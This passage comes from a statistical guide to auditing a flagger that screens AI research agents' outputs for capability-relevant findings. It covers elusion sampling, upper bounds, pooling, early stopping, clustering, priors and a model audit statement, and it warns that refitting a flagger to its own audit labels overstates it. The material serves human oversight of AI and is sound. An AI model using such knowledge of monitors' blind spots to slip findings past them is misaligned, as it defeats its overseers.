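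These are also the best results each budget can give. The flagger in the example actually missed 25 findings, so auditors who read 1,000 outputs would probably find two or three. If they find three, the best estimate is 29 missed findings (a false-negative rate of 22%), and the upper bound is 71 (42%). So 500 hours with ordinary luck gives a bound only slightly lower than 150 hours with good luck. Reading more outputs would narrow the range, but a sound audit will rarely put the upper bound below the true rate of 20%.

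### Why rare findings cost so much

Suppose another batch also has 10,000 outputs and 400 flags, but experts confirm only 10 findings instead of 100.

| Unflagged outputs read, with no finds | Upper bound with 100 confirmed | Upper bound with 10 confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 73% |
| 2,120 | 10% | 52% |
| 7,453 | 1% | 9% |

To rule out a false-negative rate above 10% in this batch, auditors would have to read about 7,450 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs, which would take about 3,700 hours. Reading the rest would take only about 1,070 more hours, so they might as well review all 9,600.

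The reason is that a rate of 10% allows 11 missed findings when experts have confirmed 100, but only one when they have confirmed 10. Auditors therefore have to rule out 12 hidden findings in one case and 2 in the other, and a random sample is much less likely to hit one of 2. With *C* confirmed findings, a limit of *t* on the false-negative rate allows about *tC* ÷ (1 − *t*) missed findings. By the rule of three, the number of reads is then roughly

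3*U*(1 − *t*) ÷ (*tC*),

where *U* is the number of unflagged outputs. (This runs somewhat high when auditors read a large share of the pile.) A longer list with the same mix of outputs costs hardly any more to audit. With 96,000 unflagged outputs and 1,000 confirmed findings, a 10% bound takes about 2,530 clean reads instead of 2,120. The list's length matters only if the extra outputs contain few findings, because findings then become rarer.

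Mohl and colleagues likewise planned their scanner test around the number of verified flaws. Lawyers have not always done so. The Rockford plaintiffs asked for a 2% margin of error, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field, and one stopping rule uses it as a constant. In the running example, reading 2,399 unflagged outputs and finding nothing would give a bound of 9% with 100 confirmed findings and 50% with 10.

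Choosing outputs more cleverly doesn't remove this limit. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a minimum number of reads for every audit, including one that uses previous labels to choose each output. Suppose auditors read *T* unflagged outputs, find nothing, and declare that the flagger missed fewer than 12 findings. If 12 findings were instead hidden at random among the 9,600 unflagged outputs, the chance of the auditors reading any of them would be at most 12*T* ÷ 9,600. If they read none, they would see what they saw before and make the same declaration, which would now be false. A false declaration may happen at most 5% of the time, so 12*T* ÷ 9,600 must be at least 95%, and *T* at least 760.

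A simple random sample needs 2,120 reads, less than three times this minimum. With 10 confirmed findings, the minimum is 4,560. A 10% bound from 300 reads requires an assumption about where the misses are, for instance that few of them have low flagger scores.

### Pooling audits from several batches

If the organisation audits a similar batch every month, it can pool the results. Suppose auditors read 300 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs each month and find nothing. Each missed finding, whichever month it comes from, has a 31 in 32 chance of being left out of the sample, so there is about a 5% chance that 94 missed findings would all be left out. The upper bound on total missed findings therefore stays at 94 however many months are pooled, while confirmed findings accumulate at 100 a month. The upper bound on the false-negative rate falls from 48% after one month to 32% after two, 19% after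 four and 9% after nine.

That 9% applies to all nine batches together. It would be true even if the flagger had missed nothing for eight months and then, after an update, missed 94 findings in the ninth. But the rate for the ninth month would be 48%, and that month is the best evidence about the flagger now in use. The organisation should therefore start a new pool whenever it changes the flagger's model, instructions or threshold. It should also start one when it changes the research agents, because a flagger that recognises one agent's usual techniques may not recognise another's. Reporting the latest batch separately also helps, since some changes go unannounced.

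Developers cause a worse problem if they change the flagger in response to an audit and then test it on the same outputs. Suppose the flagger has missed 96 findings and auditors find three of them in a sample of 300 outputs. Developers add instructions that catch those three and nothing else. The new flagger will appear to miss nothing in the same sample, although 93 missed findings remain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh labels for each redesign. Developers can still use the old labels to improve the flagger, but not as evidence that it has improved.

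### Looking at the results early

People paying for an audit by the hour will want to see results as they come in. If they stop as soon as the figures look good, they will tend to stop when chance has made the filter look better than it is.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, demonstrate this with a collection in which every document is relevant and reviewers want to find half. The reviewers choose a random sample in advance and stop once they have come across half of it. With a sample of ten, on average they stop after finding only 45% of the collection, and they fall short of half in 62% of reviews. Lewis and colleagues describe a common litigation practice with the same flaw. Reviewers sample the documents they haven't read, use any relevant ones to retrain the software, and repeat until a sample looks good enough.

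The simplest of several valid ways to look early is to divide the 5% error allowance between looks that the organisation has planned in advance. If it allows 2.5% for a look after 300 reads and 2.5% for another after 1,000, the bounds for clean samples are 53% and 25%, instead of 48% and 21%. This modest increase is worth accepting for the chance to stop 350 hours sooner.

A *confidence sequence* is a range that the auditor can recompute after every read and that remains valid whenever they stop. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) derives formulas for finite lists like this one. The freedom to stop at any point requires more reads. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), two versions of such a method estimated the share of wrong labels among 30,908 records, which was 8.09%. With a target margin of two percentage points, they typically stopped after 1,394 and 1,539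 checks. An auditor who knew the rate beforehand could have planned a fixed sample of about 730. A margin of two points would also be too wide to be useful for an elusion rate of 0.26%.

Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that fixes the quality of the result and lets the amount of reviewing vary. An organisation could use it to set the flagger's threshold. Auditors first read random outputs from the whole batch until they have a set number of findings, and they keep these from the flagger's developers. The organisation then lowers the threshold until the flagger has caught a required number of them. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the requirements are:

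| Findings in the random sample | Number the flagger must catch | Average reads to collect them in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1,110 |
| 22 | 21 | 1,750 |
| 30 | 28 | 2,380 |
| 50 | 45 | 3,970 |

A flagger with 80% recall would catch all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Checking after every small change in the threshold does no harm, because the organisation fixed the required number beforehand.

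In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman had earlier proposed a version in which the search must find all ten relevant documents in a sample, to guarantee a recall of 70%. Lewis and colleagues calculate that it guarantees about 74%, but they argue against such small samples. If the flagger has to catch every finding in the sample, a single finding with a very low score or a single labelling mistake can force the organisation to flag nearly everything. In a test on news articles, the worst total review effort for one category was 14 times higher with 14 relevant documents than with 30. The smallest sample required the least effort for a category that covered only 0.24% of articles, where each additional relevant document took about 410 reads to find. In the running example, it takes about 80.

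### Outputs that resemble each other

The bounds above assume that auditors draw outputs one at a time from all the unflagged outputs. Ten outputs from the same agent run are probably faster to review than ten from different runs, because understanding the first helps with the rest. But they are likely to be variations on the same idea, so they provide less information.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*,

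1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of outputs read from each run and *r* is the correlation between their labels. If *r* is 0, outputs from the same run are no more alike than any others, and if it is 1 they all have the same label. Dividing the number of reads by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. Here auditors read 30 runs of 10 outputs each and find nothing:

| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Effective sample | Approximate upper bound on false-negative rate |
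|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 84% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 90% |

A sample with no finds can't show what *r* is, so the cautious choice is to assume 1 and count runs instead of outputs.

Auditors who draw 300 single outputs at random avoid this problem for the batch they sample, however many near-duplicates it contains. The problem returns if the organisation wants to predict how the flagger will do next month. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy run, nearly all the methods used one published technique. A flagger that recognised that technique could do well on all 300 outputs, even though auditors had tested it on only a few ideas.

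### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis combines the sample with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each elusion rate seemed before the audit. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, 300 clean reads give an upper bound of about 95 missed findings, almost the same as the earlier bound. The Jeffreys prior, a common default that favours rates near 0% and 100%, gives about 60, the same as the approximate method Webber prefers.

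The Jeffreys prior also gives a nonzero best guess. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) tests the usual formula for this estimate, (*k* + ½) ÷ (*n* + 1), where *k* is the number of finds in *n* reads. After 300 clean reads, the formula gives 16 missed findings and a false-negative rate of 14%. That seems more sensible than 0%, but the ½ comes entirely from the prior.

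A stronger prior can determine the upper bound almost entirely. Suppose the flagger's developers cite its excellent test-set score and propose a prior equivalent to 2,000 clean reads. The upper bound is then 14 missed findings, or 13%, before the audit begins, and 12, or 11%, after 300 clean reads that take 150 hours. In the running example this prior is also badly wrong, since it gives only a 0.5% chance that the flagger has missed 25 or more findings. Earlier random audits of the same flagger would be a reasonable basis for a prior, and a much stronger one than a test-set score, though using them this way amounts to pooling them with the new audit.

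The organisation can calculate how much a clean sample, one with no findings, should change someone's estimate of what the flagger missed. If the flagger had missed only 5 findings, a sample of 300 reads would be clean 85% of the time. If it had missed 25, the sample would be clean 45% of the time. A clean sample multiplies the odds that the flagger missed 5 rather than 25 by 1.9. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the first a probability of 65%. An optimist who started at 90% would move to 94%, and a sceptic who started at 10% would move to 17%, so they would still disagree.

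*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly argues that when failures are rare enough, a safety test with no failures is almost as likely for the worse of two systems as for the better one. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 test runs per model typically showed no failures, so they could not reveal whether further training had made failures rarer. It would be just as hard to tell two flaggers apart if their audit samples contained no missed findings.

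### Fifty papers out of 31,505

A published study shows how much a small check can support when relevant items are common. To map which language-model abilities researchers study, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*) had three models screen 31,505 conference papers and a fourth settle the harder disagreements. The models kept 15,934 papers as relevant and excluded 15,571. Two experts in cognitive science then checked a random sample of 50 papers, some kept and some excluded.

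Fang and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 were excluded papers, or whether the experts considered any of those relevant. Their kappa of 0.70 apparently measures how well the two experts agreed with each other about which abilities a paper studied. It doesn't show how many relevant papers the models missed.

One can still work out what the check might have supported. If the experts read *n* excluded papers and found none relevant, and every kept paper really was relevant, the bounds would be:

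| Excluded papers among the 50 | Missed papers still possible | Upper bound on false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 4,030 | 20% |
| 25 | about 1,760 | 10% |
| 40 | about 1,120 | 7% |

The experts could have reached a 10% bound by reading 25 excluded papers, whereas the running example needs 2,120 reads. About half of all the papers were relevant, so even 1,760 missed papers would be a small share of the total. If one of the 25 had been relevant, the bound would have risen to about 15%.

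The experts didn't check every kept paper either, so the number of relevant papers among those is also uncertain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore calculate an upper limit on the number of relevant papers in the excluded pile and a lower limit on the number in the kept pile, each with half of the error allowance. If all 25 kept papers in the sample were relevant and all 25 excluded ones were not, the models could have missed up to 2,140 relevant papers and correctly kept as few as 13,750, which gives an upper bound of 13% on the false-negative rate. Fang and colleagues may well already have the labels for this calculation, and would only need to publish the counts for each pile.

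### A model audit statement

An audit report should give those counts and the limit the organisation set in advance. It should also have a label for inconclusive results. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026), a method for checking whether substitute datasets are good enough, requires researchers to register their requirements before they open the test data. Each result is then "validated", "violation detected" or "unresolved", and failing to validate something does not count as evidence against it.

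In an audit for misses, "validated" would mean that the upper bound is below the limit, and "violation detected" that a lower bound calculated in the same way is above it. This is how an organisation might report 1,000 reads with three finds:

The November batch contains 10,000 research outputs, of which version 3 of the flagger marked 400. Experts read all 400 and confirmed 100 capability-relevant findings under version 2 of the codebook. Before the audit, the organisation set a limit of 20% on the false-negative rate and a sample size of 1,000. A computer drew the sample at random from the 9,600 unflagged outputs. Auditors read all 1,000 and confirmed three findings. The best estimate is therefore 29 missed findings, a false-negative rate of 22%. The 95% lower bound is 9 missed findings (8%), and the 95% upper bound is 71 (42%), so the audit does not show whether the false-negative rate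 is above or below 20%. These figures assume that the experts and auditors labelled every output correctly, and they apply only to this batch and this version of the flagger.

### More reads, a lower threshold or a weaker claim

If the result is unresolved, the organisation can read more outputs, lower the flagger's threshold so that experts see more of them, or make a weaker claim. The best choice depends on why the result was unresolved.

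Suppose the organisation in the running example has capacity for 1,000 reads. If it uses them all on a random sample, it will likely end up with the statement above, with a bound of about 42% and some 22 findings still undiscovered. It could instead flag the 600 outputs that scored just below the threshold and have experts read them all, which would catch 21 of the 25 missed findings. That leaves 400 reads for a random sample of the other 9,000. The sample would probably contain no findings, giving an upper bound of 35%. The bound would be only slightly lower, but the true false-negative rate would fall from 20% to 3%.

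This takes 300 extra hours on every future batch, and it works only if the misses have high scores. If 4 of the 25 were in that group, the rate would fall only to 17%.

Trying several thresholds and reporting the best one would bias the result, for the same reason as stopping the audit when the results happen to look good. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a way to avoid this without extra reads. Before the audit, the organisation lists the thresholds and sets a limit on the number of missed findings. It tests the lowest threshold first, then moves up the list until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the organisation can approve a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first one that exceeds the limit. That test has a 5% chance of error however long the list is. The tests can share one random sample, so long as nobody used its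 labels to choose the thresholds.

Cormack and Grossman doubt that a fixed recall target is the right goal at all, since a search that just misses it is hardly worse than one that just meets it. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) likewise bases the decision to stop on the costs and benefits of whatever the screening is for. Applied to an audit, this suggests the following order:

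1. Ask whether any likely result of further reading would change what the organisation does with the outputs. If not, stop and report the bound it has.
2. If the best guess is above the limit, lower the threshold. More reads would mostly confirm that the flagger misses too much.
3. If the best guess is well below the limit, work out how many reads would bring the upper bound below it, allowing for a few finds. If the budget covers them, draw a new sample of that size.
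4. If it doesn't, make a weaker claim.

For the batch with only 10 confirmed findings, the organisation's review budget is probably enough only for a weaker claim. If reviewers read 300 unflagged outputs and find nothing, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the unflagged outputs contain a finding. This doesn't show that the flagger catches most findings, because the false-negative rate could still be 90%.
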